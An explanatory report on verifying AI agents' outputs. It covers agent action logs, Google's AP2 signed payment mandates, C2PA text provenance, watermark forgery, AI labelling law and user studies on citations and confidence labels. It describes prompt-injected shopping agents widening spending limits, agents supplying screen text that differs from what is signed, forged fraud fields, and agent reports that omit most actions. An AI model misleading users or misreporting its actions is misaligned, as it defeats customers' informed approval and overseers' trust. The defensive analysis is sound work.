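Studies of similar displays give reason for doubt. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Participants said they trusted the model less, but did not rely on it significantly less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered medical questions with a model that displayed how uncertain it was. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the model more, while marking it on steps in the model's reasoning made them less likely to look for information elsewhere.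 Basu's levels concern evidence rather than uncertainty, but they are also meant to guide people claim by claim, so they too could replace the user's own checks.

A runtime could show users the action log itself. An agent's own report is a poor substitute, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. But the typical session had 59 actions, and few people would read the whole log.

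*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using such logs, with 12 participants each. One participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The log was a written account of the agent's steps. A line filled in from the shop's cart would have shown the right number.

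The researchers then compared summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages that kind of judgement.

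The final design, which built on the checklist, helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. SymGen's references had a similar effect on people checking basketball scores.

These are small studies of employees at one technology company, but they suggest that people should see the outcome before the steps. After a transfer, a bank could reread the payment record and display "£300 to J. Patel: pending, 14:02", with the list of tool calls one click away.

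## Purchases confirmed on a separate signed screen

A bank's receipt can prove that a transfer went through, but not that the customer wanted it. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced on 16 September 2025, a customer's AI agent can search for a product and fill the basket, but a separate program must show her the purchase and get her signed approval before payment.

Google's reason for this separation appears in AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, which assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, therefore forbids language models in the *Trusted Surface*, the program that displays the purchase and asks for approval, although it expects the shopping agent to use one. Ordinary code must also check the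 signed documents, even at a shop whose sales agent is a chatbot.

### The signed documents

AP2 calls a signed permission a *mandate*. The first version had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate, and some research still uses those names. The current documents are:

| Document | What it states | Who signs it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The customer's conditions for a purchase in her absence, such as a price limit | Customer, or the agent's company | Shop and payment companies |
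| Checkout | The items, prices and total that the shop offers | Shop | Agent |
| Checkout Mandate | Permission to buy exactly that checkout | Customer or the agent's company; the agent itself if she is away | Shop |
| Payment Mandate | Permission to pay a stated amount to a stated shop from a stated card | Same as the Checkout Mandate | Wallet company, card network and the shop's payment processor |
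| Receipts | Whether the order and the payment succeeded | Shop and payment processor | Agent; the payment receipt also goes to the wallet company |

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign a purchase without the customer handling a key herself. In one, an outside issuer, such as a card company, gives her wallet app a digital credential, and the wallet signs with the credential's private key after she approves. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows her the purchase and signs with its own key, which the agent must not be able to access. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the signature shows only that the company says she approved, which is weak evidence if she is complaining about that company's agent.

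Both mandates contain the same hash of the shop's signed checkout, so if someone changes a price or swaps an item, the checkout no longer matches the hash. The card network receives the hash and the amount but not the list of items. AP2 requires a random element in the shop's signature so that nobody can hash likely baskets to work out what she bought.

### Shoes for $100 or $120

Suppose the agent writes in the chat, "I found your running shoes for $100." It has forgotten the $20 delivery charge, and the shop's total is $120. Under the process in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would continue like this:

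1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout for $120.
2. The agent picks one of the cards in the customer's wallet.
3. The agent prepares the two mandates and sends them to the Trusted Surface, which in this example is the wallet app on her phone.
4. The wallet draws a screen with the shoes, the shop's name and the total of $120. She approves it with her fingerprint.
5. The wallet signs both mandates and returns them to the agent.
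6. The wallet company checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token, a code that can pay only for this purchase.
7. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket and takes the payment. The shop and its payment processor each send a receipt.

The customer can notice the mismatch at step 4, but no program will detect it, because the chat message is not part of any signed document and every later check compares $120 with $120.

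If she approves without reading and later complains, the documents show that the shop offered the shoes for $120 and that her wallet signed for that amount. They would help her if the shop had charged $130, but she would need the chat history to show that the agent had promised $100. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep the documents or how a dispute would use them.

A slightly different mistake is easier for software to catch. If the agent copied its own $100 figure into the Payment Mandate, both mandates would still carry the right hash, but the shop would be trying to collect $120 with permission for $100. The shop's payment processor should refuse, because it must check that the permission matches the checkout. The wallet could also compare the two amounts before showing the screen, to prevent a failed payment.

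### What she sees must be what she signs

A digital signature covers a string of data, but a person approves what appears on a screen. If the program between them displays one price and signs another, the signature is still mathematically valid, but it isn't evidence of what the person agreed to. Security engineers call the rule against this "what you see is what you sign". European payment law has a related requirement called dynamic linking, which ties a customer's approval to a particular amount and payee.

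AP2's text follows the rule by making the Trusted Surface responsible for displaying the contents of the mandates. But in its sample request, the agent sends the wallet two separate objects, one with the text for the confirmation screen and one with the mandates. The text describes an adult Holland Lop rabbit for "USD 150.00", and the Payment Mandate gives the amount as 15000 cents. The two amounts match, but the agent supplied both. If an agent got the price of the shoes wrong, it could send "USD 100.00" for the screen along with mandates for $120, and a wallet that displayed the text as received would show the customer the wrong price.

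The wallet's signature covers both objects, so an investigator could find the mismatch later if someone had kept the screen text. But AP2's checking rules for shops and payment companies include no step for comparing the two objects. A safer wallet would ignore the agent's text and build the screen from the shop's signed checkout, just as a bank can print a balance from its ledger instead of the model's sentence about it.

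The agent also must not be able to draw on the screen, or it could cover "$120" with "$100" while the wallet signed for $120. AP2 allows the Trusted Surface to be a part of the shopping agent's own app that runs ordinary code, a separate app from a wallet or card issuer, or the phone's operating system or browser. The first option satisfies the ban on language models, but the customer may not recognise the screen because AP2 does not reserve a place for it. It could appear in the chat window, in the same style as cards the model generates.

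A fake confirmation is less useful to an attacker than a fake bank balance. A model can write "Total $100. Approve?" in the chat, but clicking it produces no signature, just as a fake camera prompt in a browser does not turn on the camera. The fake becomes dangerous when the real screen appears right afterwards and the customer approves it without reading because she thinks she has already checked the price. Showing the real screen in a separate app makes this mistake a little less likely, and requiring a fingerprint stops an agent that can operate the phone from approving the purchase itself.

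### Android Protected Confirmation

Google had already tried a stricter version of this screen, called Android Protected Confirmation, which arrived with Android 9 in 2018, first on the Pixel 3. An app supplied a short message, such as "Pay $120 to Demo Shoes". A small secure system that ran separately from Android took over the display and drew the message. When the customer pressed a physical button to confirm, a key in the phone's secure hardware signed the message. Malware that controlled Android could request a confirmation, but could not change the message or press the button.

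AP2's approval screen has weaker protection against malware because an ordinary wallet app depends on the operating system. However, AP2 mainly defends against a shopping agent that an attacker has misled, and such an agent normally can't draw over another app.

Protected Confirmation did not guarantee that people saw everything they signed. An app could attach extra data, such as a one-time code, that the signature covered but the screen did not show. If an app put the real amount in the extra data and a different amount in the displayed message, the hardware would sign both, so a bank's server had to check that the two agreed.

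The feature was optional for phone makers and does not appear to have spread far beyond Google's own phones. A bank could hardly make it compulsory when most of its customers could not use it. AP2 does not require it, and its Android sample uses digital payment credentials instead. Those are probably a sensible compromise for everyday purchases, though a bank might want something stronger for a large transfer.

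### Buying while the customer is away

A customer can also ask her agent to buy something later, when she won't be there to approve it. AP2's documentation gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent turns her request into open mandates that include her conditions. The Trusted Surface displays these mandates, and she approves them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its own key, which is listed in the open mandates. The shop and the payment companies then check the purchase against her conditions.

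These checks enforce the conditions exactly as written. If the limit is $100, a $120 checkout fails even if a shop has persuaded the agent to accept it. This does limit the damage a misled agent can do, as AP2 claims, but a model wrote the conditions, and the limit may not be the one the customer asked for. If the customer asked for $100 and the model wrote $200, the $120 checkout would pass.

AP2's second example, buying two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000, is harder. AP2 has standard conditions for shops, items, amounts, cards and dates, but none for distance from a stage. The agent could list acceptable seats if it already knew their numbers. Otherwise it would have to leave out the seating requirement, and a checkout for two seats at the back could satisfy every condition. A shop that is unsure can bring the customer back to confirm, but it has little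 incentive to question a sale.

Even a plain number can be misread. AP2 defines the price limit for a single purchase in whole cents, so $100 is 10000, but its own example gives a maximum of "100.50", apparently in dollars. Anyone who read 10000 as dollars would raise the limit a hundredfold. The Trusted Surface should print "Up to $100.00", with the currency sign and decimal point, so the customer can spot a mistake.

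The item condition has a similar weakness. It contains an identifier and a title, such as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", but the shop's check uses only the identifier. The agent fills in both. If it pairs the right title with the wrong identifier, neither the customer, who reads the title, nor the shop's check will catch the mistake.

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates last an hour, which is reasonable for a limited-edition shoe about to go on sale, but a customer waiting for a price to fall might need weeks. AP2 also tells the agent not to use a mandate for a second purchase unless the first has failed. Because the agent is the potential attacker, ordinary code has to enforce this rule. The payment companies may reject duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to.

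### A $50 camera for $80

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and built a system to test the worst of them. One demonstration shows how a customer can end up with a purchase they did not ask for even when the screen is accurate and the signatures are valid.

A customer asks her agent for a camera costing no more than $50. The agent consists of several smaller ones, one of which compares the proposed conditions with her request. An update to its instructions lets it accept differences that the context seems to justify. According to the shop's catalogue, a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and the payee will be settled at checkout. The agent therefore sets a limit of $80 and doesn't restrict who may receive the money. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost $50 and presents the rest as headroom.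 The customer approves, and every check passes when the shop later charges her $80 for the same camera.

The $80 was on the screen in this scenario. Aviv and colleagues treat the case where the screen hides it as a separate threat. They recommend that the Trusted Surface show the exact maximum, point out when the money could go to anyone, and reject a limit higher than the customer's own. To reject a higher limit, a program must have the customer's own limit, which she gave in a conversation that a model interpreted. It would be simpler to leave the box for the limit empty and have her type the number on the approval screen.

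The catalogue rates eight threats as high-risk, and a screen that differs from the signed data is not among them. This may be partly due to the scoring method, which averages a conventional severity rating with a rating for features typical of AI agents, then multiplies the result by 0.97. Even a flaw with the maximum conventional rating of 10 needs at least 4.5 out of 10 on the second rating to count as high-risk. A display error in ordinary code probably scores low on the second rating, although it would defeat the purpose of the approval screen.

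One of the eight does concern data that the Trusted Surface is supposed to collect, the signs of fraud recorded in an AP2 field. In Google's sample code, according to Aviv and colleagues, the shopping agent fills in this field and nobody checks where the data came from. A thief using his own agent and a stolen card could report a low risk and claim to have passed an extra identity check. A payment processor that believed this would skip the check.

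*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found 14 vulnerabilities in the sample code for the current version. It attributes three to the specification itself, including payee restrictions that nothing enforces. Sample code is often less secure than a finished product, but a company could follow the specification carefully and still inherit these three, so they matter more than the rest. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier test of a prototype, also concluded that signatures do not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

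None of this research tested customers. Aviv and colleagues assumed that the person buying the camera would accept the explanation about headroom. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether people read AP2's approval screen or notice a wrong total on it. The screen has an advantage over a padlock or a company name because the purchase stops until the customer responds. But people who approve several correct purchases a week may well stop reading the total.

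### Who runs AP2 and who uses it

Google released the current version in April 2026. It announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to the alliance, a payments group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for its own specifications. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how people delegate tasks to agents.

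The alliance also received Verifiable Intent, which Google and Mastercard developed. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a tamper-proof log of what a user authorised an agent to do and when. The log could help the customer with the $50 limit if it contains her own words and not just the model's version of them.

AP2 has competitors. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines it alongside MPP, ACP and x402, which handles cryptocurrency payments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised shops in October not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported in September that the three companies are working to make the rival systems compatible. With several protocols in use,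 customers could see approval screens with different layouts, which would make a fake or wrong one harder to recognise.

AP2 seems to be used very little. Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public AP2 system to test, not even a prototype, and Google's samples use mock payment providers. AP2 can plug into the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that lets agents order from shops, but in *Explaining UCP* (2026), Rijo counted only 26 sites that had adopted it by September. That month, in the World Economic Forum article *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO Alliance head Andrew Shikiar cited estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of purchases a year by 2030. He also wrote that it was still unresolved how to confirm who or what was behind an agent's purchase.

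A customer who is present may not need AP2. According to its specification, the agent can often send her to an ordinary online checkout, where the shop's own page shows the total and takes the payment. For a transfer, a bank's assistant could similarly open the bank's usual confirmation screen, with the payee and amount taken from the pending payment.

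## Provenance standards and labelling law for text

AP2's signed documents work because every company that handles the purchase expects and checks them. A bank's notice has no such protection once it leaves the bank's app. The customer may paste it into a family chat, forward it by email or ask another company's assistant to summarise it. *Provenance standards* attach evidence of origin to the content itself, so the evidence can travel with it.

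The best-known standard, publicly called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies. The standard began with photographs and video, and plain text is a recent addition.

### What a C2PA record contains

A provenance record starts with statements called *assertions*, such as which program made a file and when. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how the software that makes the record gathers these into a *claim* and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*. A standard manifest must include how the content was created, for example by an AI model. It also contains a hash of the content, which ties the record to those exact words or pixels.

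A checking program recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks up who issued the signer's certificate. C2PA keeps a list of accepted certificate authorities. A fraudster can sign a record with his own key, but the program won't find the issuer of his certificate on the list.

The authorities on the list issue certificates for approved software products, so a valid record may show only that approved photo-editing software produced the statements in it. To confirm that a particular bank vouches for them, the program needs a further signed statement of identity, which a separate working group has defined. Someone who sees a Content Credentials badge could easily assume that it confirms the bank's identity, much as people took the browser padlock for a sign of an honest website.

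C2PA (2026) reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard. In late 2025 it began a programme to test whether products handle provenance records properly. Its specifications define how software should build and check a record, but C2PA (2025) notes that they do not define how companies implement this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical white paper, calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures.

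### Attaching a record to plain text

An image file can store a provenance record alongside the picture, but a chat message consists only of characters. C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3, which it announced in February 2026. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, Encypher's documentation for a free software library. A web page can include the record in its code or link to it, and a program's source code can link to it in a comment. For plain text, the software adds the record to the end of the message as invisible characters.

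These characters come from Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. Unicode includes 256 *variation selectors*, which normally follow another character and indicate which of two ways to draw it. A byte of data has 256 possible values, so software can write each byte of the record as one selector. The customer reads "Your transfer of £300 is pending", and her phone finds the record after the last word.

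The method makes messages much longer. A 5,000-byte record attached to a message of about 30 characters becomes 5,000 invisible characters, which take up almost 20,000 bytes in the usual encoding. A service that limits message length might reject such a message or cut it short. The specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another library. C2PA also allows software to keep the record in a separate repository, which would suit a chat app that already stores its messages in a database. The invisible characters are useful mainly when someone copies a message out of the app.

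In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) object to the whole approach, arguing that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for them. Unicode's technical committee had earlier considered a proposal for two invisible characters to mark AI text, and broadly agreed that such information belongs in a document's formatting, partly because hidden characters can disrupt searches. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's placement of the characters makes such disruption unlikely. Attackers also use the same characters to hide instructions for language models, which is a good reason for email filters to delete them.

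### Copying, editing and screenshots

The table follows a bank notice that carries its record in invisible characters at the end.

| What someone does with the notice | What a checking program finds |
|---|---|
| Copies all of it into an app that keeps the characters | A valid record |
| Copies all of it into an app that deletes them | No record |
| Copies only the first sentence | No record |
| Copies only the last sentence, with the characters | A record that does not match the text |
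| Changes "pending" to "complete" | A record that does not match the text |
| Makes the same change and deletes the record | No record |
| Pastes two signed notices together | An error, because there are two records |
| Retypes it or takes a screenshot | No record |

The hash works well against a careless forger, but a careful one deletes the record. The forged text then looks the same as an honest copy from an app that removes invisible characters. A phone could sign a new record for a screenshot, but that record would show only that someone took a screenshot, not whether the words in it came from the bank.

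A fraudster can also misuse a valid record without changing it. Suppose he receives a genuine notice that his bank has limited his account. If he forwards it to another customer of the bank, the hash and signature checks still pass. The bank should therefore include the intended recipient's name, part of their account number and the time in the signed text.

If the customer asks ChatGPT to summarise her inbox, the bank's record does not apply to the summary, because the summary is new text. To keep the record useful, the application would have to check the signature itself and display the bank's original words, as Invetech's program does with quotations in its blue box. The model could then comment underneath.

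### Watermarks in word choice

A text *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, too faint for a reader to notice. The company running the model creates it by slightly biasing those choices, so the text needs no extra characters.

*Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely studied watermarking design in which a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. The lists change at every step. A detector with the key can rebuild them and count the green tokens.

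Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. Ordinary text of T tokens should then contain about T/2 green ones, give or take a standard deviation of √T/2. If the detector counts G, its score is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2).

An answer of 200 tokens with 140 green ones scores 5.7. A detector that requires a score of 4 would wrongly flag about one ordinary text in 30,000, so this score is strong evidence of a watermark. But in a notice of 16 tokens, the standard deviation is 2, and the notice would score only 4 even if every token were green. The false notice in the bank example is about that long, so the detector could hardly identify it even if a watermarked model had written every word.

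### Reversing the meaning and keeping the pattern

Designers want a watermark to survive small edits so that students can't remove it by changing a few words. Zhou and colleagues show that a forger can exploit this robustness. The forger starts with harmless text from a watermarked model and looks for the few word changes that make it most harmful or offensive. A second language model can do the rewriting. The forger needs access only to the detector, to check that the watermark is still there.

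If the 200-token answer that scored 5.7 were security advice from a bank's assistant, it might include the sentence "Never share your passcode." A fraudster could change "Never" to "Always". If each green list depends only on the previous token, this edit can affect at most two tokens, the new word and the one after it. The green-token count would fall to 138 at worst, and the score to 5.4. The detector would still correctly find the model's pattern, even though the model did not write the dangerous sentence.

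Attackers can forge a watermark in two other ways. Anyone who holds the secret key for checking a watermark can also use it to forge one, as with an HMAC. Someone without the key can collect enough of a model's answers to train another model to imitate the pattern.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Bileve, embeds a digital signature in the choice of words. The program signs the opening tokens with a private key and turns the signature into a string of ones and zeros. It then chooses each later token so that the token's hash gives the next digit. Because inserting a single word can break the signature, Bileve also adds a coarser pattern that survives edits. If the signature fails but the pattern remains, the checker has evidence that the model wrote the text and someone later changed it.

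This is a clever answer to the false attribution, but it needs a lot of text. A common kind of signature has 512 digits, so at one digit per token it would take 512 tokens, more than most chat replies contain. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two models that are small and old by today's standards.

Since then, companies have made more progress in using watermarks than in preventing forgery. Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that it had tested its SynthID-Text watermark on nearly 20 million answers from Gemini, with no noticeable effect on users' ratings. But the European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, still accepts that watermarks in ordinary text may be less reliable. Because the results could mislead, the code lets companies restrict detectors for these watermarks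 to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, so a bank customer with a suspicious message might not be able to use one.

### Text from an AI and text from the bank

Even a perfect watermark would answer the wrong question for her. Consider four messages that could reach her in one afternoon:

| Message | Did an AI write it? | Did it come from the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| "Available balance: £1,204.50", from the ledger | No | Yes |
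| "You have about £1,200, enough to cover Friday's rent", from the bank's assistant | Yes | Yes |
| "We have limited your account", typed by a fraudster | No | No |
| The same warning, written by a fraudster's model | Yes | No |

An AI label or watermark sorts the messages by the middle column, but the customer needs them sorted by the last column. The label would rightly give the customer some doubt about the assistant's arithmetic. But both the real balance and the warning that the fraudster typed himself would be unlabelled, and a customer who had learned to distrust labelled text might trust the fraudster's warning more. A fraudster who uses a model can choose one that doesn't add a watermark.

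A C2PA record could help with the last column if it carried the bank's identity. The standard has separate terms for content from a trained AI model and content from an ordinary algorithm, so the bank could describe its ledger messages accurately. But signing real notices helps expose a fake only if the customer or her software expects a signature.

A missing signature is stronger evidence that a notice is fake when more genuine notices are signed. Suppose a share s of the bank's genuine notices arrive with a valid signature and no fakes do. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that a notice is fake by 1/(1 − s). If the bank signs half its notices, the odds double. If it signs 99%, they rise a hundredfold. The comparable factor for a missing company name in a browser is about 1.07.

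How much a customer can learn from a missing signature depends on the share of her bank's notices that still have one when she sees them. Even if the bank signs everything it sends, she can learn little from a missing signature if half of the notices reach her as screenshots from her husband. She also has to notice that the signature is missing.

Software could detect a missing signature for the user. Email already does something similar with DMARC, which lets the owner of a domain publish a rule for other mail servers to reject any message that uses the domain in its sender address but fails an authentication check. A bank could publish a similar rule for chat apps, so that they refuse to display an unsigned message under its name. This would work for speaker labels, which a program can read. It would not catch text such as "Notice from your bank" in the middle of a model's summary, because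 the program would first have to recognise that the text claims to come from the bank.

### Labelling law in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on marking AI content. The table shows the main rules in the European Union, California and China.

| Rule | Visible notice | Machine-readable mark | System statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), on chatbots and agents | Required | Not required | Not covered |
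| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), on AI-generated content | Not required | Required, including for text | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), on published text | Required for AI text on matters of public interest | Not required | Not covered |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Offered to users as an option, not for text | Required, but not for text | Not covered |
| California's bot law | Needed to avoid liability in some sales and election messages | Not required | Possibly covered |
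| California's companion chatbot law | Required if users might think the chatbot is human | Not required | Not covered |
| China's labelling measures | Required, including for text | Required in files | Not covered |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July, amended it to give providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. That extension, which has just ended, never applied to the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

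The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply Article 50, though they do not bind the courts. Article 50(1) requires a chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Under the guidelines, simple rule-based replies fall outside this duty, so a program that prints a balance from the ledger needs no notice. If a service mixes AI replies with material written by people, the provider must disclose which replies came from the AI.

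That last rule comes close to what the bank customer needs. A bank that followed it carefully might label each of the assistant's replies, and the ledger's messages would stand out because they had no label. But in most cases the guidelines also allow a single prominent notice at the start. They call for periodic reminders in riskier cases, including financial advice and complaints, and warn that too many notices can cause "banner blindness". With one notice at the top of the conversation, the ledger's balance and the model's estimate would still look the same.

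Some of the other advice would have helped in earlier cases. A chatbot has to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is, which Meta's "Big sis Billie" did not do. An agent should also identify itself at key steps such as authorisation, which might help a customer tell the agent's "Approve?" prompt from her wallet's confirmation screen.

Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, which the European Commission takes to include summaries and substantial rewriting. Output that merely reproduces existing content is exempt, as are very short outputs such as single words and interface labels. The model's summary of the customer's inbox would need a mark if it were long enough. The mark would cover the whole summary, including the fraudster's notice, and would not show that the notice came from a stranger. Under the Commission's guidelines, marking focuses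 on how content came about, "not on who created the content". The guidelines also advise against processing information about the creator for this purpose, to protect personal data.

The voluntary code of practice fills in the technical details. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced it on 10 June, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. For images, sound, video and documents in a file format, Bontcheva and colleagues generally ask for both signed metadata and a watermark. For free-form text they accept a watermark alone, because such text "cannot transport metadata". C2PA had published a way to attach metadata to such text months earlier, so the drafters either thought it impractical or shared the Unicode specialists' objections. Signatories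 must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and very short text is exempt. The code also encourages fuller information about origin, which IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, takes to mean C2PA records.

Article 50(4) requires organisations that publish AI text on matters of public interest to label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A public apology written by Grok without review would arguably need a label. Apple's false BBC headline probably would not have needed one, because the guidelines do not count a chatbot's news summary as published if only the user who requested it can see it. A one-line alert would probably also be too short to watermark.

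### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed it by seven months. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The act does not cover text, so it does not apply to a false notice in a chat window unless the notice is an image.

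Two other California laws do apply to conversations. The bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using an automated account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Its definition of a bot does not mention AI, so it could cover an account that sends system statements. But a bank that openly sends automatic notices is not misleading anyone about them. The companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, which would include most bank assistants.

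China's rules go furthest on text. Since September 2025, its labelling measures have required providers of chatbots and writing tools to put a visible AI label in the text or beside it in the interface. Files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the provider. Users can ask for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. The forgery ban covers only AI labels, so a fraudster who writes "Notice from your bank" would have to be dealt with under ordinary fraud law.

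European rules on electronic identification fit the customer's problem better. They let an organisation add a *qualified electronic seal* to data. The seal is a digital signature backed by a certificate from a supervised issuer. Courts must presume that sealed data is unaltered and came from the organisation named in the certificate, unless someone shows otherwise. A bank could seal every official notice today, although Article 50 does not require it to. The customer's chat app would still have to check the seal and show her the result.

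## Experiments on labels, citations and verified marks

If the customer's chat app checked the bank's seal and drew a tick beside the notice, she would still have to see the tick, know what it meant and be more careful with notices that lacked one. Nobody appears to have tested whether people do this with real and forged notices in a chat window. The closest experiments concern citations, warnings on news headlines and labels for AI text. Many measured only how much people said they trusted what they read, which may differ from how they would act on it.

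### Irrelevant citations

A citation beside an AI answer is a little like a verified mark, because it suggests that somebody could check the statement. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a citation has to be relevant to increase trust. They recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations. Some were shown relevant web pages, and others were shown random pages from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

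Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making the citations random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves trust about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they report no direct test of that 0.13-point difference, which could easily be due to chance. They also treat ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

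Most people never looked at where the citations led. Moving the mouse over a citation revealed its web address, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Those who looked trusted the answers less, but they may have looked because they already had doubts. When people had looked at a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in answers with no citation. Looking at a random citation also didn't significantly reduce their trust in the next few answers, though there were few such cases. A bank customer who noticed that one mark was meaningless might likewise keep trusting later marks.

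### Sources and wrong answers

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded the answers people submitted after seeing an AI's answer. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. The AI, a fictional system called Theta, was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages.

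| What came with Theta's answer | Submitted it when it was right | Submitted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone helped in both columns, but when Theta was wrong, more than two-thirds of people still submitted the wrong answer. Averaged across the columns, accuracy was 44.5% with a bare answer and 52.6% with sources. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether or not it was right, and adding one to the sources removed most of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the last row is closest to ordinary use.

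Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time they could. Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a source and 49.2% when they did not, though part of that gap may be because careful people click more. When Theta was wrong, sources without an explanation raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Participants in the SymGen study also became more confident without becoming better at finding errors.

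Twenty-nine of Kim's participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because an answer had no links, and one called this "a red flag". Browser users rarely reacted to a missing company name. Kim's participants may have noticed missing links because they saw answers with and without them within about a quarter of an hour and had no other task. The missing links were not a useful warning, however, since Theta was just as likely to be right without them.

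*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) asked chatbot users what would make them confident without double-checking. The most common request among the 77 replies was for sources. These users seem to want citations so they can skip checking, whereas Kim's participants did best when they opened the source.

### What "confident" and "verified" mean to people

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young Americans about labels showing how confident a chatbot was. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Others thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

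In the experiment that followed, 5,151 American adults each looked at one screenshot of a phone conversation containing a right or wrong answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots also showed source icons or a confidence level, given as a label, percentage or sentence, and others showed nothing extra. Among people who saw a confidence level, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the stated confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, though neither affected them much.

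Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of sign no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Participants only gave their opinions about a single picture. They did not have to act on the answer, so they had little reason to study the label.

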